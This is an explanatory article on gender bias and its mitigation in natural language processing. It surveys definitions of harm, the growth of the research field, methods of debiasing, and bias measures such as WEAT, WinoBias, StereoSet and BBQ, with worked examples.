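# Gender-bias mitigation in natural language processing: its methods, its surveys and its reception

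## What do "gender bias" and "bias mitigation" mean in language technology?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language, such as translators, search engines and chatbots. Its main professional body is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Since about 2015, NLP researchers have published hundreds of papers on gender bias, which in its broadest sense means a systematic difference in how a system represents or treats people according to gender. Many of those papers propose a method of bias mitigation, or debiasing, which means changing the training data, the model or its output to reduce a measured bias. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, note that "debiased" describes the result of any mitigation technique, regardless of how well the technique worked.

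### Four technologies and their errors

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A program learns the numbers from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" is much like the step from "king" to "queen". In one well-known set of embeddings, the same step from "computer programmer" leads to "homemaker". Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues published that analogy in 2016, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) lists it among its examples of gendered errors.

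A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, so it can fill a gap in a sentence or write text one word at a time. Sun and colleagues cite a model that gave "He is doctor" a higher probability than "She is doctor". The large language models behind today's chatbots do the same but are trained on far more text, up to trillions of words and word pieces.

Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. If a cashier tells a customer that "her card was declined", the card is the customer's, but if the cashier says that "her shift ended soon", the shift is the cashier's. Readers can tell because they know about cards and shifts, whatever the pronoun. Software often relies on gender instead. The cashier example comes from *WinoPron* (2024), a test set for this task. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018),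 Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues start from an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon at the hospital, who is the boy's mother, says "he's my son". They showed that a rule-based system from Stanford linked a male or neutral pronoun to "the surgeon" but not the corresponding female one.

A machine translation system translated "He is a nurse. She is a doctor" into Hungarian and back, and produced "She is a nurse. He is a doctor." Hungarian has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so the Hungarian text loses the gender and the system has to guess it when translating back into English.

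Newer translation systems still assign a gender when the source text doesn't specify one. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, on translating 1,827 sentences into Spanish or French from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. All 15 favoured masculine forms for occupations. The worst case was "housekeeper", a job in which 96.5% of workers in the Basque Country are women. The score for Spanish corresponds to masculine forms in roughly 85% of translations. *ConGA* (2026) reports the same masculine bias in two models that translate from English into Italian.

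### What kind of harm?

In her keynote at the 2017 NIPS conference on machine learning, Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, defined bias as "a skew that produces a type of harm", according to notes on the talk from Packt Hub. This definition leaves out skews that harm no one. She added that a system can be unbiased in the statistical sense and still produce a result that a lawyer would call biased. She then divided the harms into two kinds, as she also did that year in a paper with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. NLP researchers have used this division ever since.

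An allocational harm occurs when a system gives or withholds an opportunity or a resource. Gizmodo, reporting on the keynote, gave the example of mortgage applications. Such a decision happens at a definite moment, and one can count the refusals. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that reinforces its subordination, even if nobody loses a loan or a job over it. Language systems produce representational harms more readily than allocational ones, but these harms are harder to quantify and work slowly, through attitudes and beliefs.

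Representational harm has subtypes, of which four recur throughout the literature:

| Subtype | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | The output repeats a common, often negative picture of a group | The translated nurse becomes "she" and the doctor "he" |
| Under-representation | A group appears disproportionately seldom | An image search for CEOs shows one woman, at the bottom of the page |
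| Denigration | The output contains derogatory terms | A text generator produces a slur for women |
| Recognition | The system is less accurate at perceiving a group | Speech recognition works better on male voices |

Crawford had a fifth category, ex-nomination, in which one group is treated as the norm and so goes unnamed. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate it with "politician" and "female politician". The masculine default in translation is another example.

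These categories overlap. Sun and colleagues place the homemaker analogy in all four subtypes. Researchers also disagree about how to classify unequal accuracy. Sun and colleagues treat a model that performs better on one gender's data as a case of allocation, though they list the speech recogniser under representation in their table, and Gallegos and colleagues count "disparate system performance" as representational. The classification probably depends on how the system is used. A recogniser that is less accurate for women denies them an opportunity only when it is used to make decisions about them, such as when an employer uses it to screen job interviews.

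### Three things that papers call gender bias

In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues criticized papers on bias for often leaving the term vague. In work on gender, "bias" usually refers to one of three findings.

The first is a stereotyped association, where the system ties a gender to an occupation, a trait or an activity, as the embedding with the homemaker does. The second is unequal accuracy, where the system does its task worse for one gender. The usual fairness test checks whether some measure of performance M, such as the share of correct answers, differs between groups G and G′ by less than a small tolerance ε: |M(G) − M(G′)| < ε. The third is skewed representation, where one gender appears more often in a body of text, whether people or a model wrote it. For example, fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women.

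These often occur together, but not always, and when they don't, a test for one gives little information about the others. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coreference system that links female pronouns to "secretary" with 60% accuracy and male pronouns with 20%, with the figures reversed for "doctor". Average accuracy is 40% for both genders, so the system passes the test above even though it stereotypes both jobs.

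The Basque study shows a similar split in real systems. Besides counting masculine forms, Murillo and colleagues checked whether translations *into* Basque were worse when the sentence was about a woman. They wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and scored the translations against human references. Most differences were small and not statistically significant, and the significant ones did not all favour the same gender. The Basque service Batua did better on masculine sentences from Spanish, while Meta's NLLB-200 did better on feminine ones from English. So these systems choose masculine forms far too often, but they are not much worse at translating sentences about women. But the samples are small, and automatic scores may miss subtle errors.

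Training can also make a language model write about women more often without removing its occupational stereotypes. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, a language model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They had four successive versions write 9,600 short narratives about people in 15 occupations, without stating the person's gender, and recorded whether each text described a man or a woman. Each stage of training after the first raised the odds of a woman. By the last stage the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model, and women appeared more often than in the US workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. But the stereotypes remained. Compared with an artist, a secretary had about eight times the odds of being a woman, and a carpenter less than a hundredth.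 Whether the model appears biased in women's favour or biased in the familiar way therefore depends on whether one counts the women in its output or compares occupations. The study covers one fairly small model, working in English, but an earlier study of the model's predecessor found much the same pattern.

### Four senses of "gender"

"Gender" needs taking apart too. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, draw on sociolinguistics to separate four senses.

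Grammatical gender sorts nouns by the agreement they require. The French word "table" is feminine, which has nothing to do with women. English, on the usual view, has no grammatical gender. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs.", even when the word refers to no actual person. For example, "son" is masculine in "Every son loves his parents", although the sentence is about no particular son. Referential gender arises when an expression refers to someone and marks their gender, as "she" does when it refers to a certain doctor. Social gender covers the roles, traits and expectations that a society attaches to people. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although neither noun is feminine in its grammar or its meaning.

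Many of the errors above happen when a system substitutes one sense of gender for another. "Surgeon" has no lexical gender, so a system that fails to link it with "her" is using a social expectation to decide whom the pronoun refers to. Spanish grammar requires a gender for a housekeeper, but the Basque sentence doesn't give one, so the translator uses the form most common in Spanish text, which is usually the masculine.

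The four senses need not match in one person, either. Some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" off it. Stańczak and Augenstein found that most NLP research treats gender as a variable with two values, and people outside those values meet errors that the research does not count. According to *WinoPron*, singular "they" and the newer pronoun "xe" are extremely hard for coreference systems trained specially for the task, though some versions of FLAN-T5, a general language model, handle them easily. Such errors can have allocational consequences. Cao and Daumé describe a program that extracts work histories from CVs and misses the earlier jobs of a candidate who has transitioned and changed pronouns.

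### Copying a skew and amplifying it

A system that learns from skewed text will normally reproduce the skew. It can also exaggerate it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this in software that labels photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Their bias score is a simple proportion. For cooking and women it is

b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)]

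where c counts how often the two labels occur together. In the training pictures the score was about 0.66: two-thirds of the cooks were women. In the trained model's labels for new pictures it was 0.84. The difference, 0.18, is the bias amplification for that activity. Cooking was a dramatic case. Across all activities the average was 0.05, and a little under half of them showed any amplification.

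A model can exaggerate a gender imbalance in its training data, partly because training rewards correct guesses. Suppose a program cannot tell from a picture whether the cook is a man or a woman, but has learned that 66% of cooks are women. If it guesses "woman" 66% of the time, it will be right in about 55% of cases (0.66² + 0.34²). If it guesses "woman" every time, it will be right in 66% of cases, but it will label every male cook a woman.

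Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, examined when models amplify bias in their training data. They inverted some of the images in standard collections to create two artificial groups, and controlled how strongly inversion was correlated with the label a model had to learn. When the data had no skew, there was nothing to amplify. When the skew was partial, the models consistently amplified it in their main experiments. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the label. When the group was harder to recognise, the model dampened the skew early in training. The experiments used images, but the finding suggests why models may use gender as a shortcut in text, where pronouns are very easy to recognise.

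In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) traced a gender skew from training text into a language model. They used the first OLMo because its training text, Dolma, is open to inspection. Only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were scarcer in the text than in the US workforce. The base model's output leaned further towards men. On a scale where 0 is an even split, the average imbalance rose from 0.25 in the text to 0.35 in the output.

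Later training reversed the direction, and the version tuned to follow instructions wrote about women too often in most occupations. The data do not fully explain such reversals. In OLMo 3's instruction data, Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were linked to men.

Defining bias as amplification is convenient because it requires no view of the right proportion. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model with zero amplification is exactly as skewed as its data.

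### Language as it is, or as it should be?

Every method of mitigation depends on a judgement, stated or not, about whether a model should reflect language as people use it or as someone thinks it should be. Zhao and colleagues designed theirs to bring the model's gender ratios back to within 0.05 of those in the training pictures. Even if it had worked perfectly, the model would still have labelled about two-thirds of the cooks as women. That would be a success for someone who objects to models amplifying the bias in their training data, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved for someone who thinks a model should not connect cooking with women at all.

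Gallegos and colleagues state both aims as formal conditions. Under "equal neutral associations", words for different groups must be equally likely in a neutral context, so that P(he | context) = P(she | context). Under "replicated distributions", a neutral word must be as likely to accompany a group in the model's output as it is in some reference text. If the reference text is skewed, a model generally cannot meet both conditions. Gallegos and colleagues recommend neither because, they argue, the right specification depends on values and changes over time.

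Even "as it is" leaves a choice, because text and the world differ. For the Basque housekeeper, a translator could follow the labour statistics and use the feminine 96.5% of the time, follow the Spanish convention that the masculine covers everyone, or use each gender half the time. Gadhia and colleagues compare their model with US labour statistics but say they do not consider those figures a target for models. In her keynote, Crawford raised the same difficulty about "scrubbing to neutral", one of the technical fixes then available, because somebody has to decide what neutral is.

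## How did bias mitigation become an established part of the field?

NLP research rarely addressed gender bias until about 2015. Stańczak and Augenstein searched the ACL Anthology, an online archive of papers from almost all NLP conferences, and found that the earliest paper on detecting gender bias dates from 2004. By June 2021 they had found 224. They counted 83 from 2019, 107 from 2020 and 40 from the first months of 2021, and concluded that the topic had "established itself within NLP research".

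Researchers could build on several earlier papers. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method for removing associations like the homemaker analogy from word embeddings. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues showed in Science that embeddings contain associations that psychologists had already measured in people. The 2019 review by Sun and colleagues lists four test sets, all from 2018. Three are for coreference and one is for software that detects emotion in text. These test sets probably made papers on gender bias much easier to write, because anyone with a new system can run it on one and report a score.

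### What the counts include

Stańczak and Augenstein searched the Anthology and two conferences, NeurIPS (on machine learning) and FAccT (on fairness and accountability in computing), for the keywords "gender bias", "gender" and "bias". They then removed papers that used the words in another sense, such as "inductive bias", which means the assumptions that let a learning program generalise. They added works that the remaining papers cited, some from the social sciences, and ended up with 304.

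A search like this misses papers that use other words, such as "stereotype" or "misgendering", and papers that introduce a new language model and test it for gender bias in a late section without mentioning the test in the title or abstract. Stańczak and Augenstein also set aside papers on social bias in general, many of which cover gender. Their counts for 2019, 2020 and early 2021 add up to 230, more than the 224 papers they report for the whole period since 2004, so the two figures can't describe the same set of papers. This makes the exact numbers less reliable, though the upward trend is too steep to be in much doubt.

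Gender is also the most studied kind of bias in NLP. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 273 papers released before 2024. Of these, 114 dealt with gender, 36 with race, 24 with ethnicity and 9 with age. More than 90% of the papers focused on English.

### Growth since 2021

The most recent count covers bias in AI generally. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, collected 692 papers published since 2015 and sorted them by hand into five areas. The largest was general fairness methods, with 319 papers, followed by language models and NLP with 151 and health with 115. The rest were about recommender systems and data in the form of networks. The yearly total rose from 53 papers in 2021 to 145 in 2023, then levelled off at 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. These totals cover all five areas and every kind of bias, but papers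 on general methods and on language accounted for most of the increase.

Shrestha and colleagues' collection is far from complete, especially for NLP. For 2020 alone, Stańczak and Augenstein counted 107 papers on gender bias, twice what Shrestha and colleagues found a year later for all kinds of bias in all five areas. One reason is that Shrestha and colleagues searched general databases such as IEEE Xplore and Scopus but not the ACL Anthology. Another is that they built their searches around the words "bias", "decision-making" and "artificial intelligence", and a paper about pronouns in machine translation may well not mention decision-making. So the levelling off after 2023 may not hold for gender bias in NLP.

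Researchers in the United States were first authors of 48.7% of the papers in the study, and of 58.3% of those on general fairness methods. Researchers in China had the second-largest share of first-authored papers in the language area, at 17.2%, but only 1.3% in general fairness. Shrestha and colleagues warn that their databases over-represent English-language research from richer countries, so part of this gap comes from the sample. They doubt that wider coverage would reverse it.

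Shrestha and colleagues also compared institutions and found that Google had the largest share of all authorship in general fairness research, 18.6%, but only 9.6% of first authorship. Carnegie Mellon University had 11.1% of all authorship and 15.8% of first authorship. In the language area, Google and Tsinghua University had the largest shares of all authorship, while the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford led in first authorship. The first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, so Google's researchers seem to join many projects that university researchers lead. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that this may draw the field towards problems that matter to commercial platforms, though authorship counts can't show whether it does.

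These percentages appear to be shares among a group of leading institutions only, so they don't mean that Google wrote nearly a fifth of all the papers. In research on network data, for example, the University of Virginia and Oxford together have 100% of first authorship by this measure, yet researchers in China and Germany each led 10.5% of the papers.

Judging by citations, most of these papers have few readers. The median paper in the collection has 9 citations, and the median in the language area is 6. The average across the collection is 93.5 because a handful of papers have thousands.

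### Workshops and competitions

The subfield got its own meeting in 2019, when the Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing (GeBNLP) was held in Florence alongside ACL's annual conference. ILLC's *1st ACL Workshop on Gender Bias for Natural Language Processing*, a notice from the University of Amsterdam's logic and language institute, described it as the first workshop dedicated to the issue. The organisers accepted 13 of the 19 technical papers submitted, according to their introduction to the proceedings, ACL's *Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019).

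The workshop also ran a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same problem and test them on the same data. The aim was to resolve coreference in Wikipedia passages equally well for men and women. Costa-jussà, Hardmeier and Radford (2019), in *Gendered Ambiguous Pronoun (GAP) Shared Task at the Gender Bias in NLP*, report that 263 teams entered and that the winning system came close to equal performance for both genders. Google, whose own products made gender-biased errors, helped fund and run the research from this first workshop on. It provided the $25,000 in prize money, one of the four organisers worked there, and a keynote speaker from Google Translate described how the service offers gender-specific translations.

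Submissions to the Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing (GeBNLP) averaged about 19 over the first three workshops. They rose to 33 in 2022, 36 in 2024 (there was no workshop in 2023) and 58 in 2025, when the organisers accepted 35 for the proceedings. In the preface to that volume, ACL's *The 6th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the organisers take the jump as a sign of growing interest in gender bias. But NLP as a whole was growing just as fast. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in NLP papers, reports that all the workshops at ACL's annual conference together published 721 papers in 2024 and 1,165 in 2025, an increase of 62%. GeBNLP's submissions rose by 61% over the same period, and it accounted for about 3% of the workshop papers at ACL 2025.

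The workshop's contents have broadened more clearly than its share has grown. The 2025 volume has papers on languages including Bangla, Amharic, Maltese, Filipino and Nepali, and one by Filipa Calado that criticises the field's assumptions from a queer studies perspective. The call for papers for the seventh workshop (Basta, 2026) encourages authors to go beyond two genders and to study how gender combines with race, disability, age or nationality. The organisers scheduled it online for 9 November 2026, alongside a conference in Hengqin, China. One of the eight organisers works at Meta. A separate workshop on gender-inclusive translation, GITT (2026), reached its fourth edition the same year.

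Competitions on gender bias have also spread. In 2025 NLPCC, a conference on Chinese language processing, ran one in which entrants had to detect whether a Chinese sentence was biased, classify the bias, and rewrite the sentence without it. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zan and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that won all three parts. The team trained Qwen2.5, a fairly small open model, on about 12,000 sentences for detection and 3,700 for rewriting. On the validation data, their model scored 0.87 out of 1 for detection, while GPT-4o, without special training, scored 0.82.

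The rewriting scores are harder to interpret because they measure how much the system's wording overlaps with a person's rewriting of the same sentence, so a system that removes the bias using different words gets a poor score. The teams at NLPCC also had a different task from those in Florence in 2019, editing biased sentences rather than trying to make a system equally accurate for men and women.

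### Conference tracks, ethics review and prizes

Bias is now a regular subject at ACL's main conference. The 2026 call for papers (ACL, *Main Conference*) lists "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" alongside long-standing areas such as machine translation and summarisation, with "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" as a separate area. The 2025 programme (ACL, *Conference Overview*) had a dedicated poster session on ethics, bias and fairness.

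The size of the area is unclear. In the proceedings, *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), the programme chairs report that they accepted 2,296 of 12,148 submissions for the main conference and another 2,163 for Findings, a second-tier publication. They report 124 submissions on the year's special theme, explainability, but give no separate figure for ethics and bias, and such a figure would also include a good deal of work unrelated to gender.

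NLP conferences also began to review papers on ethical grounds at about the time that work on gender bias peaked in Stańczak and Augenstein's count. The earliest entry in ACL's list for ethics chairs, *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, is for EMNLP 2020, where reviewers flagged 15 papers and the chairs rejected 6. At NAACL 2021, reviewers flagged 156 papers and the chairs rejected 4. ACL had 171 ethics reviewers in 2026. Ethics review differs from bias mitigation research in that it can stop a paper from appearing.

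Researchers working on bias later won prizes. ACL's best-paper committee now gives a special award for social impact, and the association's European conference gave one in 2024 to Anne Lauscher, who was a keynote speaker at GeBNLP the next year. In 2025, researchers from Stanford and Cornell Tech won one of ACL's best-paper awards for a test of when a model should treat groups differently. They found that making a model ignore all group differences can backfire.

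Despite this recognition, checking for bias did not become a routine part of building models. Stańczak and Augenstein noted in 2021 that most new models were still released without any study of bias, with GPT-3 as an exception.

### Two ways to sort the methods

By 2019 there were enough mitigation methods for reviewers to start classifying them. Sun and colleagues divide them by whether they require retraining the model. Retraining methods change the data or the training procedure, so they can deal with bias early or even at its source, but retraining takes time and money. Inference methods adjust a finished model's outputs or its representations of words. They take less time and money and don't require the original training data.

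Gallegos and colleagues, who cover only large language models but all kinds of social bias, use four stages:

- Pre-processing changes what goes into the model, which can be either its training data or its prompts.
- In-training mitigation changes how the model learns, for example by altering the loss function, the formula whose value training tries to make as small as possible.
- Intra-processing changes how a finished model produces its output, without further training.
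- Post-processing edits the text after the model has written it.

The table groups the seven methods from Sun and colleagues by these stages, using Gallegos and colleagues' definitions. It also includes rewriting, which Sun and colleagues do not list.

| Method | What it does | Sun and colleagues | Gallegos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Adds a copy of the training text with gendered words swapped | Retraining | Pre-processing: data augmentation |
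| Gender tagging | Marks each sentence with the speaker's gender | Retraining | Pre-processing: closest to instruction tuning |
| Bias fine-tuning | Trains on a less biased data set before the intended one | Retraining | Pre-processing: no exact category |
| Gender-neutral embeddings | Trains word vectors so that gender stays in a few chosen dimensions | Retraining | In-training: loss function |
| Adversarial learning | Trains a model so that a second model cannot guess gender from its output | Retraining | In-training: loss function |
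| Hard debiasing | Removes the gender component from the vectors of neutral words | Inference | Pre-processing: projection |
| Constrained predictions | Keeps a finished model's choices within a set gender ratio | Inference | Intra-processing: closest to decoding strategy |
| Rewriting | Replaces harmful words in the finished text | Not listed | Post-processing: rewriting |

Hard debiasing shows how much the classification depends on what one considers to be the model. In 2019 many researchers studied word embeddings in their own right. On that view, editing the vectors means modifying a finished model, so Sun and colleagues call hard debiasing an inference method. For Gallegos and colleagues, the model is a large network that takes such representations as input, so the editing happens before the model runs.

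Pre-processing is a very broad category for a similar reason. It includes swapping the gendered words in a training text and then training a model on the result, which may take a company months and a lot of computing power. It also includes adding a sentence to a prompt that asks a chatbot to avoid stereotypes, which any user can do. Sun and colleagues' distinction separates these two methods, since only the first requires training. Cheng and colleagues also separate them, sorting the methods for large language models into three groups: prompting, fine-tuning, and changes to how a model chooses its words.

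Sun and colleagues' division concerns cost and whether a method needs the training data, while Gallegos and colleagues organise methods by which parts of a system a researcher or developer can access. Access has become more important as companies have kept their best models private, because someone who can only use a model through a chat window can change the prompt or edit the answer, but can't change anything in between.

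## How is gender bias measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Researchers test these methods by measuring bias before and after applying them. Intrinsic measures are based on a model's internal representations, such as its word vectors. Extrinsic measures use its performance on a task, for example by comparing how often it resolves "he" and "she" correctly. Intrinsic measures take less work because nobody has to build an application first. But the harm happens in applications, so intrinsic measures do little to help prevent it unless low scores go together with fair behaviour there.

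### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most common intrinsic measure is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in their 2017 Science paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which psychologists use to detect associations that people may not know they have. In the IAT, participants sort words into two groups as fast as possible. In one round, male and science words belong in one group, and female and arts words in the other. In another round, the science and arts words switch groups. If participants are faster and more accurate in the first round, psychologists infer that they associate men with science.

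Caliskan and colleagues used cosine similarity in place of reaction time, which word embeddings don't have. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The test needs four lists of words. Two are lists of target words, X and Y, such as typically male and typically female jobs. The other two are lists of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female words. The association score of a target word w is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

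s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions instead of the usual few hundred, and that the attribute lists contain one word each: "he", with the vector (1, 0), and "she", with the vector (0, 1). Four invented job vectors then give these scores:

| Word | Vector | Similarity to "he" | Similarity to "she" | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
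| carpenter | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| engineer | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| nurse | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| secretary | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | 0.87 | −0.37 |

The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. With the carpenter and the engineer in X and the other two in Y, it is 0.88 − (−0.57) = 1.45.

This number grows with the length of the lists, so researchers usually report an effect size, d. It is the difference between the average scores of X and Y, divided by the standard deviation of all the target words' scores. In the example, the averages are 0.44 and about −0.29 and the standard deviation is about 0.40, so d is about 1.8.

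The permutation test then checks how often a random grouping of the same words gives a statistic at least as high. There are six ways to divide four words into an X and a Y of two words each. Only the original division gives a statistic as high as 1.45 (the next highest is 0.65), so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. Four words are therefore too few for a significant result, however biased the vectors are. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 divisions, so the p-value can be very small.

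Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a set of embeddings trained on about 840 billion words from the web. They found every association they looked for. Some were harmless, such as flowers being closer than insects to pleasant words (effect size d = 1.50). Male names were associated with career words over family words more strongly than female names were (d = 1.81). Male words were also associated with mathematics (d = 1.06) and science (d = 1.24) over the arts more strongly than female words were. In a separate analysis of 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States.

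In people, the IAT for career and family gave an effect size of 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues warn that this figure can't be compared with the one for embeddings, because the "subjects" in their test are words, so the two figures don't show that embeddings are more biased than people. The effect size, d, is also easy to misread. It can't exceed 2, so 1.81 means that the two lists hardly overlap. It also doesn't depend on the overall size of the associations. If every score in the table were a tenth as large, d would still be about 1.8. A debiasing method could therefore remove nine-tenths of the gender difference between carpenters and secretaries without changing d.

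Results also vary with the choice of words and how often those words appear in the training text. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution about WEAT results because Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. Psychologists also disagree about the IAT itself, including its reliability and its usefulness for assessing unconscious bias in people.

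### Paired sentences for pronouns

For coreference resolution, the task of working out what a pronoun refers to, researchers mostly use pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. In 2018 two groups independently published test sets of this kind. WinoBias has 3,160 sentences, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The pronoun refers to the physician, a stereotypically male job, so this sentence is pro-stereotypical. Replacing "he" with "she" makes it anti-stereotypical but doesn't change who was overwhelmed, so an unbiased system should do equally well on both. The bias score is the difference in performance:

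bias = performance on pro-stereotypical sentences − performance on anti-stereotypical sentences

Some of the sentences are easier because the grammar shows whom the pronoun refers to. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" can only refer to the physician. A system that gets the version with "her" wrong is relying on gender despite clear grammatical evidence.

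Winogender, the test set by Rudinger and colleagues, has 720 sentences. Each contains an occupation, another participant such as a patient, and a male, female or neutral pronoun.

Comparing sentences by stereotype reveals the bias that averages hide in Sun and colleagues' example of the secretary and the doctor, where accuracy is 40% for both genders. The system is right on 60% of the pro-stereotypical sentences (female secretaries and male doctors) and 20% of the anti-stereotypical ones, so its WinoBias score is 40 percentage points. With either test set, one can also calculate the gap between genders for each occupation and check whether it follows the occupation's gender ratio in US labour statistics, as Sun and colleagues describe.

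These artificial sentences are unlike what people normally write. GAP, the test set behind the 2019 competition in Florence, instead consists of 4,454 passages from Wikipedia and is used to compare a system's scores on male and female pronouns. But the passages about women are not the same as those about men, so the scores may differ because one set is harder. Sun and colleagues defend artificial sentences by arguing that people can read them without making gender-biased mistakes, so machines should be able to as well.

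### Tests for language models

CrowS-Pairs (2020) and StereoSet (2021) use paired sentences to test language models. An invented example is "The woman was too emotional to lead the team" and the same sentence about a man. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability. The ideal score is 50%.

A model that had lost its ability to process language would also score about 50%, because it would choose at random. StereoSet therefore adds a third, meaningless option to each item and combines two percentages. The first, lms, is how often the model rates a meaningful option as more likely than the meaningless one. The second, ss, is how often it rates the stereotype as more likely than its opposite. The combined score is lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50. A perfect model gets 100, and a model that always favors the stereotype gets 0. Averages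 can hide bias here too, because a model that strongly favors the stereotype in half of the items and strongly favors the opposite in the other half has an ss of 50%.

The items may also be faulty. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. They used a method from the social sciences, first identifying what each test was supposed to measure and then checking whether its items measured it. They found that the test sets often lacked a clear account of what they were measuring, and that many items rested on unstated assumptions about stereotypes. In an invented example, a model assigns a higher probability to "Norwegians eat a lot of salmon" than to "Hungarians eat a lot of salmon". The model has probably learned something about food, and it's hard to see whom this harms. If enough items are like that, it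 would be hard to tell what a score of 60% means.

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) tests a model's answers to questions instead of the probabilities it assigns to sentences. Each item has a short scene with two people, a question and three answers, one of which is "unknown" or an equivalent. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) gives an example in which a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class, and the question is who is bad at mathematics. In the ambiguous version, the scene doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "unknown". In the disambiguated version, the girl found the class too easy and the boy was afraid of failing, so the right answer is the boy.

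For disambiguated items the bias score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The bias score s runs from −1, when every answer other than "unknown" goes against the stereotype, to +1, when every one follows it. For ambiguous items, researchers multiply s by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 100 ambiguous questions and answers "unknown" 80 times, with the stereotype 15 times and against it 5 times. Then s is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5, and the ambiguous score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which papers usually report as 10%. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, whatever associations it has.

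Other tests come closer to real decisions. In BiasInBios, a model identifies a person's occupation from a biography. In DiscrimEval, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, a model decides whether to give someone a job or a loan, and the test measures how much the probability of a "yes" changes with the person's age, gender or race. This resembles a field experiment, which Caliskan and colleagues also discuss, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 CVs. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview than candidates with African American names and otherwise identical CVs. Open-ended writing tasks, such as the occupational narratives in the OLMo 3 study, require no decision but are closer to how people use chatbots.

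Good models now score almost perfectly on some of these tests. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten models in late 2024. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on BBQ and DiscrimEval, and Google's much smaller Gemma-2 9b scored between 0.95 and 1.0. Scores this high leave almost no room for later models to improve. They also don't mean that gender bias has gone, since newer models still chose masculine forms for most occupations in the Basque translation study.

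### Do intrinsic scores predict behaviour?

Much of the early work on mitigation assumed that lowering an embedding's WEAT score would make applications that use it fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found no earlier study that had tested this assumption, although they counted 34 conference papers from 2020 alone that used WEAT or its extension to whole sentences.

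To check it, they needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias, so they made some less biased than normal and others more biased. One method removes some stereotypical sentences from the training text, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to lower the bias, or some anti-stereotypical ones to raise it. The other changes the finished vectors, moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. After each change they calculated the WEAT effect size, trained a system on the vectors and measured how differently it performed for different groups. They did this for coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish, with two kinds of embedding.

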